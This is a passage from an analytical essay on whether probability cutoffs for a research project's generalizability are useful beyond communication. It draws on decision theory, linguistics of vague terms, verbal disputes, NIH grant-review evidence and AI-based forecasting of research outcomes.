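When each part's chance of working rises fourfold, from 20% to 80%, the plan becomes about a thousand times as likely to succeed. The rise is smooth, but nearly all of it comes well above 20%, so someone who works on such plans could easily feel that parts are useless up to some point and useful after it. With more parts, the rise is steeper and comes at even higher percentages. A plan with fifty parts has a 0.5% chance of success if each part has a 90% chance of working, and a 36% chance if each has a 98% chance.

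These plans support JavaNotMocha's idea that people can rely more on a dependable part, but only if the other parts are dependable too. Raising one part's chance of working from 20% to 80% adds about 25 percentage points to the plan's chance of success if the other four parts are at 80%, but only about 0.1 points if they are at 20%.

When a plan works only if every part does, different people's cutoffs for a part are also closer together. A five-part plan worth five times its cost breaks even when each part has a 72% chance of working, and one worth a hundred times its cost breaks even at 40%. For a project that is useful on its own, the break-even chances at those payoffs are 20% and 1%. People who build plans from many parts could therefore agree on a rough standard for each part even if they disagree a great deal about what the plan is worth.

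All of this assumes that the parts are independent and that the plan needs every one. If all five rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the plan is as likely to succeed as any one part, and the line is straight again. If the five parts are independent and any one is enough, a 20% chance of success for each gives the plan a 67% chance.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers have proposed a cutoff that ignores payoffs. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One motive is Pascal's Mugging, a case in which a stranger offers a thousand quadrillion happy days, by magic, in return for a little money. Under the rule *c* / *U*, any probability above zero justifies paying if the promised payoff is large enough, and the stranger can always promise more.

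In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen lists some proposed levels below which a probability can be ignored. Buffon chose one in 10,000 because it was the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton chose one in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people can reasonably differ. Even Buffon's level is a hundred times lower than the questioner's 1%, so these proposals don't justify ignoring a 1% project.

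Kosonen also thinks the proposals have serious problems. The simplest version ignores every outcome with a probability below the chosen level, but any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail, as the class of cancer therapies did when divided into single candidates. It also implies that a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize is no better than no ticket. Using the tiny chance to break ties solves that case, but not a more complicated one.

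The main objection in Kosonen's *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024) is that people who ignore small probabilities can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone uses Buffon's level and prefers a one-in-5,000 chance of an enormous prize to a small sure one. If both offers are then made to depend on a coin landing heads three times in a row, the chance of the enormous prize falls to one in 40,000, so she ignores it and pays a little to exchange it for the small prize. She loses money however the coin lands. If it lands heads three times, the chance is one in 5,000 again, and she pays to change back. If it doesn't, she has paid for an exchange that made no difference.

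The most important objection for research is that people who each ignore tiny chances can fail as a group. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. Together they would probably succeed, but if trying has a small cost and each operator ignores their own tiny chance, nobody tries. A field would give up on a bottleneck in the same way if each researcher had a very small chance of solving it and ignored that chance. The break-even rule doesn't have this problem, because a large enough payoff makes even a tiny chance worth its cost.

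The alternatives to ignoring tiny probabilities are uncomfortable too. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any view must have one of three problems. It can be timid, passing up enormous gains to avoid a slight loss of probability. It can be reckless, giving up something good and certain for a tiny chance of something vast. Or it can reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The objections to Monton's view therefore don't make *c* / *U* trustworthy for astronomical payoffs. Those objections matter less when the payoff is five or a hundred times the cost.

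*An epistemic defense of rounding down*, from the research organization Rethink Priorities, makes the more modest case that evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, so it can sometimes be reasonable to treat them as zero. In research, the evidence may already be too coarse at around 1%. Only one of the 101 promising medical findings came into extensive use, which is compatible with an underlying rate several times lower or higher. That uncertainty is a reason to distrust an estimate of 1%, but the estimate could just as easily be too low as too high.

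A researcher may also have a more ordinary reason to avoid projects with a 1% chance of being used. Kosonen (2022) explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that one argument for maximizing expected value is that the average result over many trials is very likely to be close to the expected one. A career may not contain enough trials for that. Someone who completes ten projects at 1% each has a 90% chance that nobody will use any of them, while at 20% each, the chance is only 11%. A foundation that supports a thousand reasonably independent projects doesn't have this worry. So a researcher who wants to see some of her work used may set a higher cutoff than her funder would like, even if they agree about every cost and payoff.

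### One cutoff for every project

A single cutoff on generalizability is correct for a set of projects only if *c* / (*U* − *z*) is the same for all of them. This is true when people are looking for one thing and all the candidates cost the same, as in a series of equally expensive trials for the same disease. It is nearly true of a programme that gives equal grants for similar work. A first screen can also use a single cutoff, because the assessor doesn't yet know enough to set separate ones. Otherwise, each project has its own cutoff, and even a budget bar corresponds to a different level of generalizability for each project.

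Calculating a project's own cutoff requires its cost and payoff, and anyone who has those could multiply the payoff by *G* instead of using a cutoff. The cutoff is still useful in practice because generalizability is often the hardest of the three to estimate, and it is easier to judge whether a project has more than an 8% chance of use than to estimate the exact chance.

How much value a funder loses by using one cutoff for all projects depends on where it is set. Suppose half of all projects would pay five times their cost if their results generalized, the other half would pay a hundred times, and generalizability is spread evenly between 0 and 40% in both halves. The correct cutoffs are 20% for the first half and 1% for the second. A funder who can afford every worthwhile project but applies 20% to all of them loses about 23% of the value that separate cutoffs would bring. Applying 1%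 to all of them loses only about 1%, because funding a few low-payoff projects that fail loses much less than missing one high-payoff project that would have succeeded. But 97.5% of projects pass the 1% cutoff, so it hardly helps a researcher who has time for only one.

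## Cutoffs as a way of stating a view

A person can also state a cutoff to tell others what they mean by a word, without working it out from costs and payoffs, as JavaNotMocha did with 15–30%. Nobody in the thread denied that this can clear up a misunderstanding. JavaNotMocha's conclusion that thresholds are "only useful for communication" is contentious because it rules out any other use.

### The argument behind "only"

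JavaNotMocha gave the reasoning in a few sentences. With the steps written out, it goes like this:

1. Value rises smoothly with generalizability, so nothing special happens at any particular percentage.
2. People who say "weakly general" and "strongly general" may be using different scales without noticing.
3. Putting numbers on these words shows whether people agree about the baseline distribution and differ only over language.
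4. Cutoffs are therefore useful only for communication.

It is reasonable to think that value rises smoothly for most projects, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because costs and alternatives create a break-even cutoff even when value rises smoothly. If JavaNotMocha meant only figures like the 15–30%, the remark is correct, because nobody was supposed to decide anything differently at that point, but it goes too far as a claim about all cutoffs. The two steps about language describe one use of cutoffs and don't rule out others.

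### How listeners work out what "strongly" means

People can understand "tall" without a cutoff. They know roughly how tall people and buildings are, so they expect a tall person to be much shorter than a tall building. "Strongly general" is harder to interpret because few listeners know how general research projects usually are.

Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, developed a mathematical model of how people interpret general statements such as "birds fly", using an approach Goodman had already helped apply to adjectives. They wanted to explain why people's judgements of these statements don't fit any fixed percentage threshold. About half of all robins lay eggs and about half are female, yet "robins lay eggs" sounds true and "robins are female" sounds strange. "Mosquitos carry malaria" sounds true even if only 5% of them do, but "kangaroos have spots" would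 sound false if 5% of kangaroos had spots.

In the model, a general statement is true if the share of the category with the property is above some threshold, but the listener doesn't know the threshold. She treats every threshold as equally likely and combines this with what she already believes about how common the property is in other categories. The speaker considers whether the statement would bring her beliefs closer to the truth than silence would. She learns a lot from "robins lay eggs" because many kinds of animal lay no eggs, but she learns nothing from "robins are female" because she already expects half of any species to be female.

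The same steps work for a project that somebody describes as "strongly general". A project at 40% is above twice as many possible thresholds as a project at 20%, so the description counts twice as much in favour of 40%. Hearing it multiplies the listener's probability for any level *G* by *G* / *A*, where *A* is the average generalizability of the projects she has in mind. If the speaker says nothing, her probabilities stay as they were, which amounts to multiplying by 1. In the simplest version of the model, speakers choose between the two options in proportion to these multipliers, so

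chance that a speaker calls a project "strongly general" = *G* / (*G* + *A*).

A project of exactly average generalizability has a 50% chance of getting the label. Tessler and Goodman predict the same 50% for "robins are female", and earlier studies found that people rate that sentence as neither true nor false.

The baseline has a large effect. The next table shows the model's results for the two invented fields from earlier. One has a central problem and an average generalizability of 5.3%, and the other has many small problems and an average of 26.5%.

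| | Field with one central problem | Field of many small problems |
|---|---|---|
| Listener's average guess for a "strongly general" project | 12% | 43% |
| Listener's average guess for the threshold | 6% | 21% |
| Chance that a speaker gives the label to a project at 12% | 69% | 31% |

Two listeners can therefore understand the same two words correctly and still guess percentages that differ by more than a factor of three. The assumption that every threshold is equally likely is crude, since "strongly" probably suggests a fairly high one. A higher range of thresholds would raise the guesses in both columns, but the listeners would still be relying on different populations.

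JavaNotMocha pictured alignment as something like the field with one central problem. A listener who shared that picture would guess that "strongly" starts at around 6%, far from the stated 15–30%. This supports the idea that people use different scales without noticing, and that stating numbers helps. But she still couldn't tell whether JavaNotMocha had an unusually demanding standard or believed alignment contained more general projects than she thought it did.

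Qing and Franke (2014) explain thresholds somewhat differently, through reasoning about the best way to use language in a given context. Their model links the statistics of a comparison class that people can see to their judgements about whether an adjective applies. In the thread, neither person could see the other's comparison class.

General statements about research have the same problem. Tessler and Goodman predict that "sharks don't eat people" will sound slightly wrong, even though it is true of perhaps 95% of sharks, because for most other kinds of animal it is true of almost 100%. Suppose that 95% of narrow alignment projects go unused. The formula above gives a 66% chance that someone who thinks half of all research goes unused will say "narrow projects go unused", and a 49% chance for someone who thinks 99% of all research does. These two people could disagree about that sentence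 while agreeing that 95% of narrow projects go unused.

These statements are also about what a speaker expects, which may differ from what has happened so far. "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica" can be true if that is her job, even if no such mail has ever come. If all nine Supreme Court justices happened to have even social security numbers, people would still reject "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers", because they wouldn't expect it of the next justice. A researcher may call a method general before anyone has used it, or refuse to call it general after several lucky successes. Past rates of use are therefore only a partial guide to the baseline a speaker has in mind.

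### What people hear in probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research, has tried for years to fix the meanings of vague words such as "likely" and "unlikely" by defining each one in its reports as a range of probabilities. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked people to read sentences from the 2007 report and put a number on each term. Their answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even when the readers had the definitions in front of them.

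*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, found the same pattern across 25 samples of people in 24 countries, working in 17 languages. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed this line of research in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. People tended to read terms for high probabilities as meaning lower ones than intended, and terms for low probabilities as meaning higher ones. The ranges they gave for different terms overlapped heavily, and some people reversed the intended order of the terms. Giving them the table of definitions helped only slightly.

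If the same is true of "weakly general", defining the phrase once isn't enough. If a reviewer announces that it means less than 15% and then uses it in forty reviews, many readers will probably still substitute their own figures, which are likely to be too high for the least general projects. This matters because a project's expected value is proportional to its generalizability. Mistaking a 1% project for a 5% one overestimates its value fivefold, while mistaking an 80% project for a 70% one underestimates its value by only an eighth.

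JavaNotMocha's assumption that a person has a stable cutoff to report has some support. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person mostly interprets words like "likely" consistently, but people differ a great deal from one another. One person may always take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Other studies have found less consistency, because a person's interpretation shifts with context, including how common they think an event is to begin with. We would expect this shift if listeners infer thresholds from a baseline.

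*Verbal probabilities* also notes that people interpret ambiguous words differently depending on how severe or memorable a hazard's consequences are. Someone who calls an alignment technique "strongly general" while discussing human extinction may mean something different by it than they would when describing a gas station.

None of these experiments tested the word "general", and "likely" is probably an easier case because it has a customary range, which "strongly general" lacks. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, cites earlier research that places "likely" at around 60–80%.

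One remedy is to put the numbers next to the word every time. Budescu (2016) recommended that the IPCC do this and let authors narrow the range when the evidence allows. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, for example, an author with better evidence could write "likely (65–75%)".

Many organizations still prefer words, partly because they worry that numbers create an illusion of rigour. The questioner had a similar reservation about giving probabilities for something as abstract as generalizability. A range deals with part of this worry, since 15–30% implies much less precision than 22%, but it doesn't help someone who has no idea which range to give.

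### Barring the disputed word

JavaNotMocha hoped numbers would show that the disagreement was only semantic. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. In one of his examples, one person says that Michael Jordan is tall, meaning for an academic, and another says he isn't, meaning for a basketball player. They agree about his height. If two people argue over whether a 20% project is strongly general, but each has a different field in mind, their dispute may also be verbal.

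To apply the test, you bar the disputed word and any synonyms, then ask whether the two sides can still say what they disagree about. People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may find they have nothing left to disagree about once they can't say "planet". People who argue over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can still disagree about whether he killed his ex-wife with a knife, so their dispute is about facts. LessWrong users call a similar exercise "tabooing" a word.

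In the thread, the words to bar are "general", "weakly" and "strongly". Four questions remain:

| Question without the disputed words | Answers in the thread |
|---|---|
| Definition: what event does the percentage refer to? | Inclusion in the final solution for JavaNotMocha, use in later work for the questioner |
| Population: which projects do they have in mind, and how are the percentages spread? | The questioner suspected a difference, but neither gave figures |
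| Ranking of pairs: if one project is five times less likely to be used than another, is it usually more than five times as tractable and useful? | JavaNotMocha said no and expected the questioner to say yes |
| Label: at what percentage does a speaker change the word they use? | JavaNotMocha said 15–30%; the questioner gave no figure |

Only the label is purely a matter of wording. The definition looks like one too, but a disagreement remains after applying Chalmers's technique of replacing the disputed word with a separate term for each meaning, here "general-in-solution" and "general-in-use". Both people can agree that if a cure replaced today's HIV drugs, the drugs would be high in general-in-use and zero in general-in-solution. But they would still disagree about which should guide a researcher. The questioner preferred general-in-use partly because they doubted that science has central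 problems, and anyone can state that doubt without using the disputed word.

The ranking of pairs also passes the test, because it is about how tractability and usefulness change as the chance of use falls. The questioner never confirmed the view JavaNotMocha attributed to them, but their defence of weakly general work suggests that the two disagreed on this.

Chalmers adds that a remaining disagreement should be part of the original one, so that settling it would at least partly settle the original. There is some evidence on this in the thread, where the questioner wrote that 20% is worth a person's time on their own model and that 1% is enough on JavaNotMocha's. So by their own account, adopting JavaNotMocha's picture of the field would have changed their cutoff. Part of that change may come from the difference in definitions, but probably not all of it.

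The dispute was therefore only partly about semantics, although JavaNotMocha had hoped it was entirely so. Stating the 15–30% range helped reveal the other differences by prompting questions that a vaguer statement might never have raised.

The exercise also casts doubt on a point they seemed to agree on. The questioner suggested that "more general is better", and JavaNotMocha agreed before either knew they were using different definitions. Chalmers points out that agreement, too, can be merely verbal. Suppose one project has a 50% chance of later use and a 1% chance of inclusion in the final solution, while another has a 10% chance of each. JavaNotMocha would call the second project more general and the questioner would call the first more general, even though both agree that more general is better.

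This method is a rule of thumb, and Jenkins (2013) argues in *Merely Verbal Disputes* that existing accounts of such disputes have problems. Chalmers acknowledges that the method can fail when barring a word leaves people without the vocabulary to state a real disagreement. That isn't a danger here, because people can still talk about probabilities, solutions and later work.

### People who never compare notes

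Some disputes about words have practical consequences. Chalmers gives the examples of laws, contracts, promises and conventions, where people may need to settle what a word covers before they can act. A cutoff can become such a convention, and then it affects what people do as well as helping them understand each other.

Suppose a foundation asks ten reviewers, who never meet, to pass only "strongly general" proposals. Five use the phrase for anything at or above 10%, and the other five for anything at or above 40%. A proposal at 25% then passes or fails depending on who reads it. If the foundation sets the cutoff at 20%, all ten would pass it. The reviewers only need to believe that the others are using the same figure, even if they don't think value jumps at 20%.

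The benefit can be greater when people divide up work. Two research groups might share the field of many small problems, so that one takes the strongly general projects and the other takes the weakly general ones. If the first group takes projects above 30% and the second takes those below 15%, nobody takes the projects at 30%, 20% and 15%. If the first group instead starts at 15% and the second goes up to 30%, both groups take all three. Almost any cutoff would prevent both the gap and the duplication, as long as the groups share it.

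A defender of JavaNotMocha's claim could still call this communication, because the foundation has to announce its cutoff. The claim may be true in that broad sense, but it no longer implies that cutoffs are useless for choosing research, because the announced figure determines which proposals the reviewers pass and which projects each group takes on. If "communication" includes instructions and agreements about what to do, there is no clear line between communicating a cutoff and using it to choose research.

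People have to understand the convention in the same way. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that many organizations have dictionaries of uncertainty terms, but these vary greatly and researchers have tested only a few. They developed evidence-based methods for standardizing the terms so that everyone in a community understands them. Different standards do little harm until one community relies on another's reports. For example, a foundation that counts later use and a laboratory that counts inclusion in the final solution could both adopt a 20% cutoff and still pass very different projects.

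Reviewers also need to make similar estimates. If one puts a proposal at 15% and another at 30%, a shared cutoff of 20% won't make them agree. They will at least know that they disagree about the proposal and not about the standard, which is useful if someone later compares their reports.

A shared cutoff can exclude projects that some funders would otherwise support. Suppose five funders work independently and set their cutoffs at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A project at 12% can get support from two of them. If they all move to 20%, nobody will support it, however much it would be worth if it worked. When a field has good reason to diversify its research, as Kaj argued, a mixture of cutoffs can be better than a common one. The case for a shared cutoff is strongest within one organization, or between groups that have agreed to divide the work.

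Labels can also carry a judgement. Chalmers notes that whether a community counts an act as "torture" can greatly affect people's attitudes to it, even if they already agree on what happened. "Weakly general" is a much milder term, but it isn't neutral to people who have just read Wentworth's warning about worthless work. If people already undervalue weakly general projects, as the questioner thought, where a field draws the line may affect who wants to work on projects near it, however valuable those projects are.

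### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

When people use a cutoff to describe projects, they leave out most of what they know about them. In the field of many small problems, a 20% cutoff gives a project at 20% the same label as one at 70%, but a different label from one at 15%. If a colleague whose break-even cutoff is 8% receives a list of which projects passed and which failed, four of the five failures are good enough for her, but she can't tell from the list which four.

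She also couldn't use the list to compare projects by ratio, as JavaNotMocha recommended. She would need to know that one project is three and a half times as general as another, but the list marks both only as "passed".

Statisticians call this kind of simplification dichotomizing. If generalizability follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a label that divides projects at the middle has a correlation of about 0.80 with the original figure. It keeps about 64% of the information, measured by the square of the correlation. A label that only the top tenth receive has a correlation of about 0.59 and keeps about 34%.

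Suppose somebody wants to find out whether more general projects take longer, and the true relationship is weak and roughly linear on that scale. She would need about 1.6 times as many projects with labels that split them at the middle as with the original percentages, and almost three times as many with labels for only the top tenth. The more selective cutoff loses more because it gives so little information about the 90% of projects that fail it.

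Cutoffs are often a poor way to communicate, which is awkward for the view that they serve only communication. Two people discussing a project can exchange their estimates of its generalizability. After that, neither learns anything more about the project by hearing the cutoff at which the other starts saying "strongly".

A stated cutoff is more helpful when someone has already used words like "weakly" and "strongly" many times. If a reviewer has labelled forty projects this way without giving percentages, a reader can learn something about all forty once the reviewer says that "weakly" means below 15% and "strongly" means above 30%. The reader gets only an upper or lower limit for each project, but estimating them all again could take the reviewer days. JavaNotMocha offered the 15–30% range in a similar situation, after both participants had already made claims about "weakly" and "strongly"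 general work.

In new assessments, including the percentage is worth a few extra words. A reviewer might write that a project is "strongly general (25–35% chance of later use within ten years, a level that about one alignment project in ten reaches)". This follows Budescu's advice to put a range beside the word, and adds the definition, the time limit and the population. A reader who disagrees with the label can ignore it and compare the range with her own break-even cutoff.

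## How cutoffs and forecasts have performed in research funding

A reader who compares a reviewer's estimate with her own break-even cutoff is relying on the estimate to fall on the correct side. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people's estimates of generalizability are accurate enough for this. Most of the indirect evidence comes from funders, whose reviewers score proposals for overall merit. Researchers can then check whether grants with better scores led to more publications, citations or patents. This can show whether experts distinguish better proposals from worse ones, but not whether anyone can tell a 15% chance of use from a 25% chance, because the reviewers didn't estimate probabilities.

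### Ranking proposals and drawing a line

The best evidence concerns NIH, which for decades ranked applications and funded them roughly in order. It sends each application to one of about 200 committees of scientists. One to three members read the application and score it for its significance, approach and innovation, the investigator's skill, and the research environment. The committee then usually drops 40–50% of applications. It discusses the rest, and every member scores them. NIH averages each application's scores and converts the average into a percentile, where 0 is best. For most of those decades, each NIH institute funded applications from the best percentile down until its money ran out. The worst percentile that an institute would normally fund was its payline.

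A payline is a percentile cutoff whose level depends on the budget. It isn't a break-even cutoff, because NIH tells reviewers to ignore costs. Institutes funded only 14% of applications in 2013, and some set their paylines at around the 10th percentile.

According to NIH (2025), about half of its institutes and centers had set paylines, but none would rely on them from January 2026. Directors now consider scores and written critiques together with health priorities, career stage, geography and available funds. NIH (2026) acknowledged that applicants may find it harder to judge their chances from their scores.

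In August 2026, NIH proposed to stop releasing exact scores as well. Applicants and program staff would see only whether an application was "Most Competitive" (the top 25%), "Competitive" (the next 25%) or "Not Discussed" (Cobb, 2026, *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*). Applications at the 2nd and 24th percentiles would get the same label. NIH is taking comments until 13 October.

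### What review scores predict

In 2015, two economists published an analysis of 137,215 research project grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the publications that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those publications received by 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its publications. Reviewers might appear to predict success just by favouring well-known applicants, so the economists compared grants from the same committee and year and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution.

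After these adjustments, a score about 10 percentile points worse (one standard deviation) went with lower output on every measure:

| Outcome | Difference for a score 10 points worse |
|---|---|
| Publications | 7% fewer |
| Citations | 15% fewer |
| Patents | 14% fewer |
| Publications among the 5% most cited | 16% fewer |
| Publications among the 0.1% most cited | 22% fewer |

The reviewers therefore knew something about the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show. They were best at recognizing exceptional work. Grants with scores near 0 produced about 0.05 more publications in the top 0.1% than grants with scores near 10, a difference as large as the average for all grants. But the economists found no sign that reviewers screened out work that few people would cite any better than the applicants' records alone would have allowed. This is some evidence against Wentworth's claim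 that worthless work is predictable, though the committees had already rejected the weakest proposals, which may be the easiest to recognize.

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about the scores from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because paylines seldom went beyond the 20th percentile. Among these, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. If you picked one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

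Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can distinguish good proposals from bad ones over the full range of scores, but argue that they can't in the range where funders have to choose. The difference in range explains less of their disagreement with the economists than this suggests. Over the full range, the economists found 5.3 more citations for each point of improvement, before adjustments. Given how widely scores and citations varied in their sample, scores accounted for about 0.9% of the variation in citations, almost the same as in the narrower range. The average effect was stronger among the best scores, where each point of improvement came with about 2.9% more citations for grants at 15 or better, compared with 1.6% for all grants.

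The two analyses mostly disagree about which question matters. The economists asked whether better scores go with better results on average, and they do. Fang and colleagues asked whether a score predicts how a particular grant will turn out, and it barely does. In their data, a score 10 points better went with about 96 more citations on average, but citations for grants with the same score had a standard deviation of about 600. A funder with thousands of grants can gain from that average difference, but a researcher whose one application falls just outside the payline has good reason to feel that luck decided it.

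Earlier studies of single institutes, one with just over 400 grants and another with 1,492, had found no correlation between scores and productivity. A study of 400 grants would often miss a relationship this weak, but the larger study should probably have found it. Fang and colleagues also point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while paylines became stricter, which could make better scores look more predictive than they are. The economists' adjusted figures largely avoid this problem because they compare grants from the same year.

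Expected output does not change abruptly at the payline. The average grant led to 0.10 patents that acknowledged it directly. For a score one percentile point worse, that figure falls by about 1.5%, to 0.0985, yet that point may decide whether an applicant gets several years of funding or none. The differences are clearest among the very best scores. Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. The economists found that expected output fell as scores worsened up to the 50th percentile, but fell fastest among the best scores. Under NIH's proposed labels, the staff who choose what to fund would not see these differences.

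The studies offer some evidence about overriding a cutoff. About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, so NIH staff must have made exceptions for them. Among these, the grants with the worst scores tended to have more citations. Staff apparently chose these rare exceptions well, but that doesn't show that directors will choose as well now that no application is presumed to deserve funding because of its score.

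Both analyses cover only grants that NIH funded, so neither can show what rejected projects would have achieved. Both measure output, mostly through publications and citations, which is at best loosely related to later-use generalizability. A project could score well because it will produce many papers, even if those papers apply to only one way of solving the wider problem.

### Drugs with links to low-priority grants

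Another way to test a cutoff is to move it and see which research it would have excluded. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* summarizes a 2025 study he wrote with the economists Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat. The team used review scores to identify the bottom 40% of the grants NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007. They called these grants "at-risk" because a budget 40% smaller would probably have eliminated them.

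They then looked for links to 557 drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. The counts below come from Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) and MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*:

| Link between a drug's patents and NIH research | Any NIH grant | At-risk grants |
|---|---|---|
| A patent directly acknowledges a grant | 40 drugs (7.1%) | 14 drugs (2.5%) |
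| A patent cites at least one article from a grant | 331 drugs (59.4%) | 286 drugs (51.4%) |
| At least a quarter of the citations are to at-risk research | – | 65 drugs (11.7%) |

One of the 286 drugs is Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukemia. The study shows that grants a stricter cutoff would have rejected contributed to the research that drug developers cite. It is less clear how much the drugs depended on those grants.

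A patent may cite an article for many reasons, and the team warns that one citation doesn't mean the drug "could never have been developed in its absence". Other articles may have supported the same point. Even if a finding was essential, another laboratory might have made it a year or two later, or the same researchers might have found money elsewhere. Showing that a drug needed an at-risk grant would require knowing what would have happened without the grant.

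Counting any link also makes it easy for a drug to qualify. If only 30% of the NIH-funded articles cited in drug patents came from at-risk grants, a drug whose patents cited six such articles, chosen independently, would have an 88% chance of citing at least one from an at-risk grant. Of the 331 drugs with a link to NIH research, 86% had a link to at-risk research, which could occur even if reviewers were reasonably good at ranking grants.

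The direct acknowledgements test the ranking better because each identifies a particular grant. If the scores were useless and each of the 40 drugs had exactly one grant behind it, about 16 would have been linked to grants in the bottom 40%. The team found 14, but 40 drugs are far too few to distinguish a weak ranking from a useless one.

To address the problem of incidental links, the team required that at least a quarter of a patent's citations be to at-risk research. This makes it more plausible that a drug depended on that research but doesn't prove it, since a patent with four citations can qualify with one. In Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH*, Azoulay said that the study took some shortcuts and that people should take it seriously "even if they don't take it literally".

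The study could also understate how much would have been lost with a smaller NIH. It leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and other biologic drugs, medical devices and surgical techniques, and any NIH grants after 2007. Like the earlier patent study, it misses discoveries that contributed to a drug only through later research. As Good Science Project notes, the patents on the first CRISPR treatment for sickle cell anemia don't cite the 1992 research that led to CRISPR. MIT News adds that cuts would probably have ended some scientists' careers early.

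Still, the percentages can't serve as estimates of generalizability. They show that about half of the *drugs* had a link to at-risk research, whereas setting a cutoff requires the share of at-risk *grants* that led to something. If there had been 100,000 at-risk grants and each of the 286 drugs had drawn on ten different ones, only 2,860 grants, or just under 3%, would have a link to a drug. Whether a 3% chance justifies a grant depends on what the drug is worth, how much the grant contributed and what else the money could have bought. A stricter cutoff that loses some valuable drugs could still be right, though a few drugs as valuable as Gleevec would make up for many failed grants.

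### Forecasting which idea will work

AI research gives faster feedback than medicine because researchers can test many ideas on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, released in June 2025, is probably the clearest recent comparison of expert and machine forecasts. Its team collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 pairs and combined it with a program that looks up related papers. They tested this system on 1,585 pairs published after the model's training data ended.

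In natural language processing, the system in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) chose the better of two research ideas 64.4% of the time. The 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. The team tested whether the system relied on superficial clues, such as how complicated an idea was, and found that it didn't. The system used GPT-4.1, and current models are considerably stronger, so a newer system might score higher.

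A system that is right about two times in three can help narrow down a list. Suppose a researcher runs a knockout contest among eight ideas, with the system judging each pair. If it had the same 64.4% accuracy in every match, the best idea would win about 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% if a coin decided each match. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) proposes this sort of shortlisting, using much smaller models to compare pairs of ideas before anyone runs an experiment. The best idea would still lose most contests, so the researcher would do better to test several finalists if she has the resources.

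These forecasts are closer to JavaNotMocha's pairwise comparisons than to a cutoff, because the system only has to rank two ideas, not judge whether either is good enough to pursue. They also predict performance on today's benchmarks rather than generalizability, and an idea that wins on those benchmarks may be useless once the field changes its methods. In the road trip example, this would be like predicting which of two gas stations has cheaper fuel, which is useful but doesn't help predict whether the friends will drive past either of them.

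The experts' poor result is still discouraging, because they were comparing two specific methods in their own field with a fairly immediate measure of success. Predicting whether a result will fit the eventual solution to a whole problem should usually be harder, unless the work is so general, like the snacks, that almost any solution would use it.

### Two projects near a 20% cutoff

Even people who estimate generalizability fairly well will make many mistakes close to a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 20%, the true figures for two projects are 15% and 25%, and a reviewer's estimates can be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction. She might put the first project anywhere from 7.5% to 30% and the second anywhere from 12.5% to 50%, so she could place either one on the wrong side of the cutoff.

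If the errors are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a 20% cutoff has these results:

| Projects that pass | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only the 25% project, as intended | 47% |
| Neither | 24% |
| Both | 19% |
| Only the 15% project | 10% |

So when the reviewer uses the cutoff, she separates the projects correctly less than half the time. But she gives the stronger project the higher estimate about 80% of the time, so someone who only has to choose one of the two would do better to compare the estimates and ignore the cutoff.

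More reviewers help if their errors are independent. With four estimates per project, averaged on a logarithmic scale, the cutoff separates the two projects correctly about 79% of the time. Four reviewers who share an assumption help much less. If they all believe that Alice will take the I-5, they will all overrate the same gas station, and averaging won't remove that error.

The share of passing projects that are above the cutoff also depends on how common strong projects are. Suppose a funder receives 90 projects at 15% and ten at 25%, with one reviewer for each. About 26 of the weaker projects and seven of the stronger ones will pass. Nearly four-fifths of the passing projects are then below the cutoff, even though each weaker project was more likely to fail than to pass. A funder who knows that strong projects are rare should be suspicious of an estimate just above 20%.

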